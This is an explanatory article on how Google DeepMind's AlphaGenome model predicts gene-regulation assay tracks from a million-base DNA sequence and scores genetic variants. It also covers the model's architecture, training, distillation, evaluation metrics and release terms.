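# How AlphaGenome predicts gene regulation from DNA sequence

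## What AlphaGenome predicts and what each readout measures

AlphaGenome is a deep learning model that takes a stretch of DNA about one million letters long and predicts what laboratory experiments on gene regulation would measure along it. Gene regulation determines which genes a cell uses, how strongly it uses them and what form their products take. Google DeepMind announced the model on 25 June 2025 (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025, *AlphaGenome*), and the full account appeared in *Nature* on 28 January 2026 (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). In November 2026, *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that also takes a tissue, cell type or cell state as input.

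Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion base pairs (bp), written with the letters A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of that sequence that the cell copies into RNA. For protein-coding genes, the cell then translates the RNA into a protein. Nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA, yet a liver cell and a neuron use different genes. Much of the difference comes from proteins that attach to DNA outside the protein-coding stretches. Different cell types contain different sets of these proteins.

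AlphaGenome is a sequence-to-function model. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models, defines "function" as molecular activity that an assay measures, which excludes effects on the cell, the organism or its evolution. For example, AlphaGenome might correctly predict how much RNA a liver sample would yield from a gene, but that prediction wouldn't show whether that amount makes anyone ill.

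AlphaGenome predicts genome tracks. A track is a series of values along the genome from one assay in one tissue or cell type, with one value for each base or for each bin of neighbouring bases. A track's resolution is the length of DNA that each value covers.

### From transcription factor to finished RNA

The readouts are easiest to understand in the order of the steps by which a cell switches on a gene, although this order is a simplification because the steps overlap and influence one another in a living cell. The example here is *LDLR*, which encodes the receptor that liver cells use to take LDL cholesterol out of the blood. Avsec and colleagues use this gene to illustrate the model's output in HepG2, a laboratory line of liver cancer cells. *AlphaGenome*, a 2025 preprint with the full methods, explains how Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues turned the raw results of each assay into training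 data, which determines what the predicted numbers mean.

Transcription factors are proteins that recognise short DNA patterns, or motifs, and attach to them. Experimenters find where a factor binds using ChIP-seq (chromatin immunoprecipitation with sequencing). They chemically fix proteins to the DNA, break the DNA into fragments, pull out one chosen protein with an antibody, and sequence the fragments attached to it. Fragments pile up where the protein was bound. The value in a ChIP-seq track is the fold change over a control sample, so 1 means no enrichment and 8 means eight times the control signal. AlphaGenome predicts one such value per 128 bp. Each experiment covers one factor in one kind of cell. Because the common cell lines do not make every factor, Avsec and colleagues accepted some experiments on genetically modified cells, though they preferred unmodified ones.

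The next step is the opening of chromatin, which is DNA together with the proteins that package it, chiefly the histones it winds around. Other proteins have trouble reaching tightly packed DNA, and transcription factors help loosen it when they bind. Two assays measure this accessibility by exposing the genome to an enzyme. DNase-seq uses DNase I, which cuts exposed DNA, and ATAC-seq uses Tn5 transposase, which inserts short tags into it. Both assays yield counts of cuts or insertions at individual bases, which Avsec and colleagues scaled so that each track sums to 100 million.

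ENCODE, the public consortium that supplied these data, also distributes processed versions of the signal, but Avsec and colleagues used the raw alignments because processing can blur differences between single bases. In base-level data, a high count partly reflects enzyme bias, since each enzyme acts on some sequences more readily than others. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq use different enzymes, so they measure the same property with different biases.

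Enzymes also attach small chemical groups, called histone marks, to the histones. A mark's name gives its position. For example, H3K27ac is an acetyl group on the lysine (K) at position 27 of histone H3. H3K27ac and H3K4me1 accompany active regulatory DNA, H3K36me3 lies along genes that the cell is transcribing, and H3K9me3 and H3K27me3 accompany repression. ChIP-seq measures the marks too, using an antibody against the mark instead of one against a transcription factor. The units and 128-bp resolution are the same. Google DeepMind's user documentation (*Model output metadata*) lists 24 marks for the original model. A mark is a sign of activity or silence at its location, but the assay alone cannot establish that the mark caused it.

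Transcription of a gene starts at its promoter. Other stretches of DNA, called enhancers, increase transcription, often from far away. In 465 of 471 experimentally validated enhancer–gene pairs, the enhancer and gene lie within 1 Mb (one million base pairs) of each other, according to Avsec and colleagues. Enhancers can act over such distances because DNA folds and brings distant sites together. Researchers measure this folding with two methods, Hi-C and Micro-C. In both, they fix the folded DNA, cut it, join ends that are close together in space, and sequence the joined pieces. Micro-C uses an enzyme that cuts the DNA into smaller fragments than Hi-C does.

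The result is a contact map, a square grid in which each cell describes a pair of places. Two places 10 kb (10,000 bp) apart touch more often than two places 500 kb apart simply because less DNA separates them, so the raw counts say little about special contacts. The training data correct for this. If x is the contact count for a pair and m is the average count for all pairs at that distance, the value is

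y = log((x + ε) / (m + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A pair that touches exactly as often as its distance would suggest scores 0, and one that touches twice as often scores about log 2. AlphaGenome predicts contacts between bins of 2,048 bp, which makes a grid of 512 by 512 for its million-letter input. That is coarse next to an enhancer, which may be only a few hundred base pairs long. Contact also falls short of proof that an enhancer affects a gene, since DNA can touch without consequence.

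When the promoter is active, the enzyme RNA polymerase begins to copy the gene into RNA, and the cell puts a chemical cap on the front end of the new molecule. CAGE (cap analysis of gene expression) captures capped RNA and sequences the start of each molecule, so a CAGE track shows how many RNA molecules begin at each base. According to the documentation, some CAGE signal also appears along exons, away from any start site. PRO-cap (precision run-on sequencing of capped RNA) detects capped ends on RNA that the polymerase is still making. It therefore measures the start of transcription more directly than CAGE, whose counts also depend on how long the finished molecules survive. AlphaGenome has PRO-cap data for only six human samples, with one track for each DNA strand, and for no mouse samples. AlphaGenome 2 does not predict PRO-cap.

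The new RNA copy of *LDLR* contains exons and introns. During splicing, the cell cuts out the introns and joins the exons to form the finished molecule. Each intron begins at a donor site and ends at an acceptor site. Cells can splice the same gene in more than one way, for instance by skipping an exon, and AlphaGenome has three outputs that describe the outcome.

Suppose a gene has three exons, and 100 RNA fragments cross the boundary at the end of exon 1. In 80 of them, exon 1 is followed by exon 2, and in the other 20 it is followed directly by exon 3.

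- The splice site output is the probability that a base is a donor or an acceptor at all. It should be near 1 for the acceptor of exon 2, a real site, even though the cell sometimes passes it over. This output does not vary by tissue.
- Splice site usage is the number of fragments that use the site, divided by that number plus the fragments that skip it. For the acceptor of exon 2 it is 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8.
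- The splice junction output concerns pairs of sites. It gives a count for exon 1 joined to exon 2 and another for exon 1 joined to exon 3, here 80 and 20 before scaling.

Splice site usage alone doesn't show how the other 20 fragments were spliced. They might have skipped exon 2 or entered it at a different acceptor nearby. Junction counts distinguish these cases.

RNA-seq measures how much finished RNA has accumulated in cells. Experimenters break the RNA into fragments, convert them to DNA and sequence them. The track records coverage, the number of fragments that overlap each base, scaled as if each experiment had produced one million fragments of 100 bases. In HepG2 cells, coverage across *LDLR* rises over the exons and drops between them. Researchers usually estimate a gene's expression by adding up the coverage over its exons. This total depends on both how fast the cell makes the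 RNA and how long the RNA lasts, so a gene with modest promoter activity can still have high coverage if its RNA lasts long enough.

All three splicing outputs come from the same experiments as the RNA-seq tracks. Avsec and colleagues reprocessed the data from those experiments to find fragments that span a splice junction. Agreement between predicted splicing and predicted coverage is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate assays would be. For human ENCODE samples, the researchers kept only junctions that also appeared in GTEx, a project that collected tissues from deceased donors, so the training data lack junctions found only in cell types that GTEx did not sample.

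### The 11 output types

The steps above involve seven readouts, which AlphaGenome predicts as 11 output types. The resolutions and human counts below come from Google DeepMind's documentation, and the mouse counts come from the preprint.

| Readout | Output type | What one value means | Resolution | Human tracks | Mouse tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription factor binding | ChIP-seq for transcription factors | Fold change over control | 128 bp | 1,617 | 127 |
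| Chromatin accessibility | DNase-seq | Scaled count of enzyme cuts | 1 bp | 305 | 67 |
| Chromatin accessibility | ATAC-seq | Scaled count of enzyme insertions | 1 bp | 167 | 18 |
| Histone modifications | ChIP-seq for histone marks | Fold change over control | 128 bp | 1,116 | 183 |
| DNA contacts | Contact maps (Hi-C, Micro-C) | Log ratio to the average contact at that distance | 2,048 bp | 28 | 8 |
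| Transcription initiation | CAGE | Scaled count of capped RNA ends | 1 bp | 546 | 188 |
| Transcription initiation | PRO-cap | Scaled count of capped ends on RNA in the making | 1 bp | 12 | 0 |
| Splicing | Splice sites | Probability of a donor or acceptor | 1 bp | 4 | 4 |
| Splicing | Splice site usage | Fraction of RNA using the site | 1 bp | 734 | 180 |
| Splicing | Splice junctions | Scaled count for a donor–acceptor pair | 1 bp | 734 | 180 |
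| Gene expression | RNA-seq | Scaled coverage by RNA fragments | 1 bp | 667 | 173 |
| Total | | | | 5,930 | 1,128 |

AlphaGenome predicts both CAGE and PRO-cap at single-base resolution. Published comparisons sometimes score CAGE at 32 or 128 bp, but only because the older models they include predict in bins of that size.

Many assays measure the two DNA strands separately, and the totals count each strand as its own track. Most tracks are averages. Avsec and colleagues averaged experiments that shared an assay and a tissue or cell type, and for each GTEx tissue they included all donors whose samples had passed GTEx's quality checks. They used only untreated cells from ENCODE, so the tracks describe baseline conditions and not how a cell responds to a drug or an infection. Coverage is also uneven, so a liver cell may have a measured track for one readout and none for another. ChIP-seq accounts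 for 2,733 of the 5,930 human tracks (46%), while the 28 human contact maps come from only 12 kinds of sample.

### Why non-coding variants are hard to interpret

These predictions are of practical interest mainly for studying variants, the places where one person's DNA differs from another's. Most variants are non-coding, meaning they lie outside the sequence that specifies proteins. Avsec and colleagues put the share at more than 98% of observed human variation, citing *The sequences of 150,119 genomes in the UK Biobank* (Halldorsson, Eggertsson and colleagues, 2022). A larger release from the same British health study puts it at about 98.9%. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,122,378,508 small variants, of which 12,563,849 were coding. More than half of the total lay between genes.

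The high share of variants in non-coding DNA matters because there is good evidence that parts of this DNA are functional. Halldorsson and colleagues divided the genome into 500 bp windows and looked for those with fewer variants than expected from their sequence. A shortage suggests that natural selection has removed harmful changes there. Among the 1% of windows with the strongest shortage, 87% were non-coding.

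The genetic code helps predict how a coding variant changes a protein's amino acids. For example, changing the codon GAG to GTG replaces glutamate with valine in any cell that makes the protein. Regulatory DNA has no comparable lookup table. Nagai and colleagues point out that many different sequences can produce similar regulatory activity, and that the same sequence can have different effects in different cell types.

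A non-coding variant can act at any of the steps described above. Near *LDLR*, a single-letter change might disrupt a transcription factor's motif and leave the chromatin closed. Another might weaken a distant enhancer without changing the promoter's sequence. A change deep inside an intron could create a false splice site, and the cell would make faulty RNA even though it had switched the gene on normally. All three might reduce the amount of working receptor, but they would affect the assay results differently. An experimenter who measures only one readout in one cell type can easily miss the effect.

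The human genome has too many possible single-letter changes to test them all. Google DeepMind (2026) put the number at roughly 9 billion in its September 2026 announcement of AlphaGenome Atlas, a catalogue of AlphaGenome's predictions.

### QTLs and fine-mapping

Biologists can learn about variants without editing DNA by comparing people who already differ. A quantitative trait locus, or QTL, is a variant statistically associated with a measured level. If the average expression of a gene is 10 in people with no copy of a variant, 8 in people with one copy and 6 in people with two, the variant is an expression QTL (eQTL) with an effect of −2 per copy. The prefix depends on the readout: caQTLs are associated with chromatin accessibility, dsQTLs with sensitivity to DNase I, bQTLs with transcription factor binding, sQTLs with splicing, and paQTLs with the place where the RNA ends.

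A variant classified as an eQTL can affect a gene's expression through another step, such as splicing. In GTEx data, the C allele of rs9610445, a variant on chromosome 22, is associated with lower expression of *APOL4*. Avsec and colleagues found that the variant appears to disrupt a splice donor motif, so expression may fall because the cell splices the RNA incorrectly.

Many tests of AlphaGenome rely on QTL studies, so the limits of those studies matter when judging the model. QTL studies need enough carriers of a variant to make a comparison, yet 46% of the single-letter variants that Halldorsson and colleagues found occurred in only one person. They also need tissue that researchers can obtain from many people. People inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks, so if one variant changes a gene's expression, its neighbours will show the same association even if they have no effect.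 Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues note in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that QTL studies do not clearly separate the variant responsible from its neighbours.

Fine-mapping uses statistics to estimate how likely each of these neighbouring variants is to be the cause. This is possible because some people carry one variant without the other. For a block of three variants, the estimates, called posterior inclusion probabilities, might be 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, and a researcher would take the first variant as the probable cause. For rs9610445 the probability exceeds 0.9. Benchmarks treat such variants as causal, but even if the statistical model is right, about one in ten variants with a probability of 0.9 is not the cause, so a perfect predictor would still be marked wrong on some of them.

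### The measures of performance

Tests of AlphaGenome repeatedly use four measures. Two compare one set of numbers with another, and two assess how well a score separates two classes of items.

Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 for measurements of 1, 2 and 3 give r = 1, even though each prediction is twice the measured value. r therefore shows whether predictions follow the right pattern, regardless of their overall scale. A few very large values can dominate it, and Avsec and colleagues compress several kinds of track with log(1 + x) before computing it.

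Spearman correlation (ρ) is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of values. Predictions of 1, 2 and 100 for measurements of 1, 2 and 3 have a Spearman correlation of 1 because they are in the right order, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.87.

Either measure depends heavily on which values are compared. Suppose one gene has measured expression of 100 in liver and 120 in brain, and another has 5 in liver and 4 in brain. A model that predicts 120 and 100 for the first gene, and 4 and 5 for the second, gets the direction of both tissue differences wrong. Its Pearson correlation across all four values is still 0.96, because it predicts high expression for the first gene and low expression for the second. A model can therefore have a high correlation across genes and still predict differences between tissues poorly.

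The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (auROC) suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a variant causes a change in expression. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two causal variants score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-causal ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the causal variant scores higher in three of the four causal/non-causal pairs, so the auROC is 0.75, compared with the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

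The area under the precision–recall curve (auPRC) measures how well a model concentrates true positives at the top of its ranking. Precision is the share of selected items that are truly positive, recall is the share of all positives that are selected, and auPRC averages precision as recall rises. Random guessing gives an auPRC roughly equal to the share of positives in the data. Suppose one variant in 100 is causal and a model ranks it fifth. Four non-causal variants rank above it and 95 below, so the auROC is 95/99, or 0.96. With the usual way of averaging, the auPRC is only 1/5, or 0.2, but that is twenty times the chance level of 0.01. An auPRC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of positives, and values from benchmarks with different shares are not comparable.

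## How the model turns a DNA sequence into predictions and variant scores

### Two trade-offs in earlier models

Researchers had been building sequence-to-function models for about ten years before AlphaGenome, and they had to choose between a long input and fine resolution. SpliceAI, a 2019 model of splice sites, and BPNet, a 2021 model of transcription factor binding, predict a value for every base, but their inputs are at most about 10 kb long, so they cannot account for an enhancer 50 kb from a gene. Enformer (2021) accepts roughly 200 kb but predicts only one value per 128 bp, and Borzoi (2025) accepts roughly 500 kb but predicts only one per 32 bp. Bins of that size are too coarse to locate a splice site exactly, and a shift of a single base there can change every amino acid that follows.

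Avsec and colleagues attribute this trade-off largely to limits on computing. Enformer and Borzoi relate distant positions using transformers, which compare every position with every other. A million bases form about 1.1 trillion pairs. Grouping the same DNA into bins of 128 bp leaves 8,192 positions and 67 million pairs, about 16,000 times fewer.

Developers also had to choose between predicting many readouts and predicting one well. ChromBPNet predicts chromatin accessibility, Orca predicts DNA contacts, and Pangolin predicts splicing. Someone studying a variant with an unknown mechanism would need all three and have to reconcile scores on different scales from models trained on different cells. Even the specialized splicing models SpliceAI and Pangolin score individual splice sites but not the junctions between them. Enformer and Borzoi each predict several readouts, but neither predicts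 DNA contacts, and Borzoi represents splicing only indirectly, through RNA-seq coverage. These broader models could also be less accurate than specialized ones, particularly on splicing.

AlphaGenome avoids much computation by relating distant parts of the DNA sequence at coarse resolution and then restoring the detail. According to Google DeepMind (2025), training one model before distillation took four hours and half as much computation as training the original Enformer.

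### From a million letters to shared representations

The input sequence is 1,048,576 (2²⁰) base pairs long, so the network can halve it repeatedly without a remainder. Four numbers represent each base, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the other three. A separate input specifies the species, human or mouse.

Avsec and colleagues chose an input length of about 1 Mb because the enhancer and gene in nearly all validated pairs lie within 1 Mb of each other. An input centred on a variant covers somewhat fewer of these pairs because it extends only 524,288 bp in each direction, so a gene 800 kb from the variant would fall outside it. Even when an enhancer is within the input, the model may not give it the right weight. Avsec and colleagues list accounting for regulatory DNA more than 100 kb away as a remaining difficulty.

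The network is based on U-Net, a 2015 design for biomedical images that shrinks its input and then expands it. AlphaGenome shrinks the input with an encoder made of convolutions, which are small filters that slide along the DNA and apply the same calculation at every position. This suits motifs because they can occur anywhere. The first filters span 15 bases and produce 768 numbers for each base. The encoder then repeatedly filters the result and keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the number of positions each time. After seven halvings, 8,192 positions remain, each covering 128 bp and described by 1,536 numbers. At this stage, each position contains information only about its own 128 bp and the 513 bp on either side.

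Nine transformer blocks then bring in information from farther away. In each block, every position i computes a weight for every position j and takes a weighted average of what all 8,192 positions contain. The weight is proportional to exp(a), where

a = 5 tanh((q · k / √128 + b) / 5).

Here q is a list of 128 numbers computed from position i, k is a similar list computed from position j, and q · k is large when the two lists match. The network also rotates both lists according to their positions, so the result depends on the distance between i and j. The tanh function keeps a between −5 and 5, so one position can outweigh another by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Each block makes eight such calculations in parallel with different versions of q. Through these calculations, the numbers that describe a promoter can include information about an enhancer 300 kb away.

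The term b comes from a two-dimensional representation of the same DNA. Before alternate transformer blocks, starting with the first, the network averages groups of 16 neighbouring positions into 512 bins of 2,048 bp. It then computes or updates 128 numbers for each of the 512 × 512 pairs of bins. The network uses these numbers mainly to predict contact maps, but it also computes b from them, so training on DNA contacts can influence which distant positions it combines when it predicts gene expression.

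Finally, a decoder restores single-base resolution in seven steps. At each step, it doubles the number of positions by repeating each one, then adds the representation that the encoder produced at the same resolution. Adding this representation restores the local detail that the halvings removed and combines it with the long-range information in the transformer output.

| Stage | Positions | DNA per position | Numbers per position |
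|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,048,576 | 1 bp | 4 |
| After the encoder and transformers | 8,192 | 128 bp | 1,536 |
| Pairs of bins | 512 × 512 | 2,048 bp on each side | 128 |
| After the decoder | 1,048,576 | 1 bp | 768 |

A million positions with 768 numbers each take up a great deal of memory during training. Avsec and colleagues therefore split each input into eight chunks of 131 kb and processed them on eight connected processor cores. Each core also received 1,024 bp from the neighbouring chunks, so that the filters had real DNA at the edges, and discarded the results for the overlap. The transformers need information from the whole input, so the cores exchanged data at that stage, which allows an enhancer in one chunk to affect the predictions for a gene in another.

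The model has about 450 million trainable parameters. The encoder, transformers and pair representations hold 63% of them and contribute to every readout, so most of what the model learns about DNA is shared across readouts. Another 25% are in the decoder, which is used for readouts at single-base resolution. The remaining 12% are in the final layers, where the network branches into separate readouts.

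### How one representation becomes thousands of tracks

The final layers are called output heads. For RNA-seq, CAGE, PRO-cap, accessibility and ChIP-seq, the prediction at one position of one track is

s × log(1 + exp(w · h + c)),

where h is the list of numbers describing that position, and w, c and s are values learned for that track. The logarithm and exponential keep the prediction above zero, as a count must be. The liver and brain RNA-seq tracks use the same h and differ only in w, c and s. The original model can therefore predict only the tissues and cell types that had tracks in its training data, whereas AlphaGenome 2 takes the tissue or cell type as an input.

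Other outputs need small changes to this scheme. The splice site head calculates five probabilities that add up to 1, one each for a donor and an acceptor on each DNA strand and one for neither. The splice site usage head keeps its values between 0 and 1. For contact maps, the network averages the numbers for the pairs (i, j) and (j, i), because contact has no direction, and then applies a linear formula.

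Splice junctions require a different method because each one links two sites, a donor and an acceptor. Calculating a value for every pair of bases would again mean handling a trillion pairs, so the network considers only likely splice sites, up to 512 per strand during training. It reduces the description of each site to a shorter list of numbers, then rescales the list for each tissue and adjusts it for the site's position. If u is the list for a donor and v the list for an acceptor, the predicted junction count in that tissue is log(1 + exp(u · v)). Because the count depends on both lists, the same donor can have a high count with one acceptor and a low count with another.

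During training on measurements, the candidate splice sites come from the RNA-seq data. To score a variant, Avsec and colleagues combine sites from the data with sites that the model predicts in the sequence with or without the variant. Otherwise the model would miss any new splice site that the variant creates.

### Training on measured tracks

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts tracks for a piece of the reference genome and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference from the measurements. For most tracks, Avsec and colleagues took the measure of this difference, the loss, from Borzoi. They divide the input into eight segments and treat the total signal separately from its distribution. If a segment has n positions with measured values y and predicted values x, and Y and X are their sums, the loss is

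(X − Y log X) / n − 5 Σ y log(x / X).

The first term is smallest when the predicted total equals the measured total. The second is smallest when each position's predicted share of the total equals its measured share. A prediction with every peak in the right place but twice the correct height would do well on the second term and poorly on the first. The factor of 5 gives the second term more weight.

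RNA-seq has an additional loss that compares each gene's expression across tissues. It penalises the model for predicting the wrong differences between tissues, such as liver and brain, even when the gene's overall level is right. Contact maps use squared error, and the splicing outputs use losses suited to probabilities and counts. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the losses from all output heads.

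Each pretraining run lasted 15,000 steps of 64 intervals, or 960,000 intervals in total. The human genome contains only about 3,000 non-overlapping 1 Mb stretches, so the network trained on the same DNA many times. To add some variation, Avsec and colleagues randomly shifted each interval by up to 1,024 bp and, half the time, replaced the sequence with its reverse complement, which is the same DNA read from the opposite strand.

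All of this DNA came from the human and mouse reference genomes. During pretraining, the network never received two people's versions of the same stretch with a separate measurement for each. It had to learn what a motif does by comparing places in the genome with and without it. To predict a variant's effect, the network must apply what it learned to a single-letter change at one place, which is a different task from predicting the track along a new stretch of DNA.

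### Cross-validation and distillation

A model could do well on DNA from its training set by memorising the measurements. To check for this, Avsec and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation. They adopted Borzoi's division of each genome into eight sections and trained four versions of the model, called folds. Each fold uses six sections for training, one for making design choices and one for the final test, and the held-out sections differ between folds. AlphaGenome's input is longer than Borzoi's, so a test input could extend into training DNA. To prevent this, they removed every test interval whose 1 Mb input overlapped a training input.

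For scoring variants, the AlphaGenome team wanted a single model that had learned from the whole genome. They trained 64 more models on all eight sections, each from a different random start. These "all-folds" models were the teachers for distillation, in which one student model with the same architecture learns to reproduce their predictions.

The student trains on altered versions of familiar sequences, which pretraining did not provide. In each million-letter input, Avsec and colleagues replaced 4% of the bases (about 42,000) at random. They also added, on average, one insertion, deletion or inversion of up to 20 bp. No laboratory has measured these altered sequences, so the student's targets are the tracks that the teachers predict for them.

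Because running all 64 teachers on every example would be slow, the researchers put one teacher and a copy of the student on each of 64 graphics processors (GPUs). At every step, each copy learned from its own teacher on a different piece of DNA, and the researchers averaged the updates. Over 250,000 steps, which took about three days, the student's predictions approached the average of the 64 teachers' predictions. Averaging reduces errors that differ between teachers, but the student still learns any error they all share. The trained student predicts a variant's effects on all readouts in less than a second on an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

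Results from different models therefore appear side by side in the published comparisons.

| Test | Model used |
|---|---|
| Tracks on unseen DNA | Pretrained models, each tested on the sections its fold held out |
| Tracks compared with Enformer | A model retrained on Enformer's training intervals |
| Tracks compared with Borzoi | A model trained on Borzoi's fold 1, then fine-tuned on Borzoi's own tracks |
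| Splice sites and junctions on unseen DNA | The average of models trained on fold 1 |
| Effects of variants | The distilled student |
| Ablations | Newly trained models, usually four for each setting |

The student's teachers had trained on the whole reference genome, including the DNA around every test variant, so the variant tests don't cover unseen regions. Predicting the variants' effects is still a new task, because neither the teachers nor the student trained on measurements of those effects. For most of these tests, Avsec and colleagues chose the scoring method using variants on 15 chromosomes and reported results for variants on the other eight, to avoid tuning the method to the test results.

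### Scoring a variant

To score a variant, AlphaGenome makes predictions for two sequences centred on it, the reference (REF) and the alternative (ALT). This gives two tracks for each assay and tissue, each a million bases long. A variant score is a single number that compares the two tracks over a region suited to what the assay measures.

The formulas below come from *How variant scoring works*, a page in Google DeepMind's user documentation. The page now describes AlphaGenome 2, but for these readouts it matches the methods in the 2025 preprint. Σ is the sum of the predicted values in the region, and ln is the natural logarithm.

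| Readout | Region compared | Score | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatin accessibility, transcription initiation, transcription factor binding | 501 bp centred on the variant | log₂((Σ ALT + 1) / (Σ REF + 1)) | Yes |
| Histone modifications | 2,001 bp centred on the variant | log₂((Σ ALT + 1) / (Σ REF + 1)) | Yes |
| Gene expression | The gene's exons | ln(mean ALT + 0.001) − ln(mean REF + 0.001) | Yes |
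| Splice sites and splice site usage | The whole gene, including introns | Largest absolute value of ALT − REF | No |
| Splice junctions | Pairs of splice sites in the gene | Largest absolute value of ln ALT − ln REF | No |
| DNA contacts | All contacts of the variant's 2,048-bp bin within 1 Mb | Mean absolute value of ALT − REF | No |

A positive accessibility score means that the ALT version is more accessible, and a score of 1 means roughly double the signal. The added 1 prevents division by zero and shrinks the score where there is little signal. Doubling the sum from 100 to 200 gives a score of 0.99, but doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 gives only 0.13.

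The local scores cover only the area around the variant. If a variant in an enhancer closed the chromatin at a promoter 50 kb away, the accessibility score would not include that change. The expression score could still reflect any resulting change in expression, because it compares the gene's exons wherever they lie in the input. AlphaGenome calculates this score only for genes that fit entirely inside the input, so a very long gene may not have one.

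Factors other than the rate of transcription also affect the expression score. If a variant makes the cell skip an exon, coverage of that exon falls, which lowers the gene's mean coverage. The *APOL4* variant rs9610445, which probably acts through splicing, has a predicted expression score of −1.52, which corresponds to about 22% of the reference level. You can't tell from the score alone whether splicing is involved.

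The splicing scores use the largest change in the gene because a single broken junction can ruin the RNA even if hundreds of other positions stay the same. A large score shows that something has changed, but not whether the cell skips an exon or uses a new site, so a researcher has to look at the predicted junctions themselves. Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* combines the three outputs as

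splice site score + usage score + junction score / 5.

The first two scores cannot exceed 1, while junction scores typically reach about 5, so the division puts all three on a similar scale. Avsec and colleagues use this sum in most of their splicing tests.

Another score uses the predicted RNA-seq coverage near the end of a gene to estimate whether a variant moves the place where the RNA ends. The active-allele score records the higher of the REF and ALT signals, rather than the difference between them, to show whether the variant lies in active DNA.

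Insertions and deletions shift the DNA that follows them, so the scoring software realigns the two tracks before comparing them. For an insertion, it keeps the highest value among the inserted bases, and for a deletion, it fills the gap in the ALT track with zeros.

### A worked example

Suppose a single-letter variant lies in an enhancer 40 kb from a gene, and AlphaGenome makes the following predictions for liver. All the numbers are invented.

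- **Accessibility:** the sum over 501 bp falls from 239 to 119. The score is log₂(120 / 240) = −1.
- **Gene expression:** the mean over the gene's exons falls from 2.0 to 1.6. The score is ln(1.601) − ln(2.001) = −0.22, a drop of about 20%.
- **Splicing:** no splice site probability in a gene that contains the variant changes by more than 0.01, and no usage value by more than 0.02. The largest change in a junction is from 50 to 45, which gives a score of 0.105. The combined score is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.105 / 5 = 0.05.
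- **DNA contacts:** if the variant's bin had only four contacts, with changes of 0.02, 0, −0.05 and 0.01, the score would be (0.02 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.02.

The scores are consistent with a variant that weakens an enhancer and thereby lowers expression, with almost no effect on splicing. An experiment could test this, for example by measuring which proteins bind at that site in liver cells. The scores alone don't prove the mechanism, because all four come from the same model, and a single mistake about the enhancer could affect both the accessibility and expression scores.

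It is also hard to tell from these numbers alone which effect is more unusual. The accessibility score is further from zero than the expression score, but the two scores have different formulas and typical ranges.

### Quantile scores

Avsec and colleagues put scores on the same scale by comparing them with the scores of common variants. They scored 348,126 single-letter variants on chromosome 22, each found at a frequency above 1% in at least one human population group. Variants this common are less likely to have severe effects, since natural selection tends to keep harmful ones rare. A variant's quantile score is its rank among these common variants for the same readout and track.

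For scores that show direction, the researchers rescale the rank to run from −1 to 1. If p is the share of common variants with a lower score, the quantile score is 2p − 1. In the invented example, suppose that 0.5% of common variants have an expression score below −0.22. Then p = 0.005 and the quantile score is −0.99, so the predicted drop would be unusually large. Splicing and contact scores have no direction, so their quantile scores run from 0 to 1.

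The *APOL4* variant's quantile score rounds to −1.00, the end of the scale. A variant with an even larger predicted effect would have the same score, and only the raw scores would distinguish the two. A quantile score near 1 can also come from a tiny raw change if common variants hardly affect that track. The quantile score measures how unusual a prediction is, not the probability that the variant causes disease.

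The number of tracks creates another difficulty. By construction, about 1% of common variants pass a threshold of 0.99, in either direction, on any one track, so across several thousand tracks the average common variant will pass it on dozens. An example table in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring*, which lists a raw and a quantile score for each combination of variant and track, has 121,956 rows. A search for the most extreme value in such a table will almost always find something that looks striking. Choosing the relevant tissue and readout beforehand is safer.

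### In silico mutagenesis

In silico mutagenesis uses many variant scores, each describing one change, to find out which bases a prediction depends on. The software replaces each base in a region with each of the three other bases and scores every replacement. A 2,000 bp region therefore has 6,000 variants to score.

Suppose the reference base is G, and changing it to A, C or T gives accessibility scores of −0.6, −0.9 and −0.3 (again invented), which average −0.6. The contribution of the G is the reference score, which is 0 by definition, minus this average, or +0.6. A positive value means the G raises the predicted accessibility compared with the alternatives. If researchers draw each letter with a height proportional to its contribution, a motif that matters to the prediction appears as a run of tall letters, which they can compare with known transcription factor motifs.

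Avsec and colleagues also repeat the procedure on the ALT sequence, because a variant can change the importance of the bases around it. They found the splice donor motif at the *APOL4* variant by comparing the two versions over 20 bp.

Since AlphaGenome predicts all its readouts together, the same set of replacements yields a separate map for accessibility, expression and every other readout. If the same motif stands out for both transcription factor binding and expression, a researcher can propose that binding at the motif affects expression. The maps show which bases affect the model's predictions, and these may differ from the bases that matter in a cell. They can also miss redundant motifs. If either of two neighbouring motifs is enough to keep an enhancer active, changing one base at a time may have little effect on the predictions in either motif.

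At one second per variant, a single GPU can score 6,000 variants in one enhancer in 100 minutes, but it would need about 285 years to score the roughly 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. Google DeepMind has scored these changes for AlphaGenome Atlas, so researchers can look up a score without running the model.

### Release and access

Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome in June 2025 and opened an online interface (API) for non-commercial research. Researchers could submit sequences and variants, but the model ran on the company's computers. In January 2026, DeepMind released the code and trained parameters (weights) with the *Nature* paper, which let outside groups run and modify the model on their own machines.

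The code is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence, but Google DeepMind restricts the weights to non-commercial use by non-commercial organisations, such as universities and research institutes. The same terms cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any new model trained on its predictions. The company also released the training, validation and test data, except for the GTEx tissue data, which it left out for licensing reasons. Anyone repeating the full training must obtain and process those data separately.

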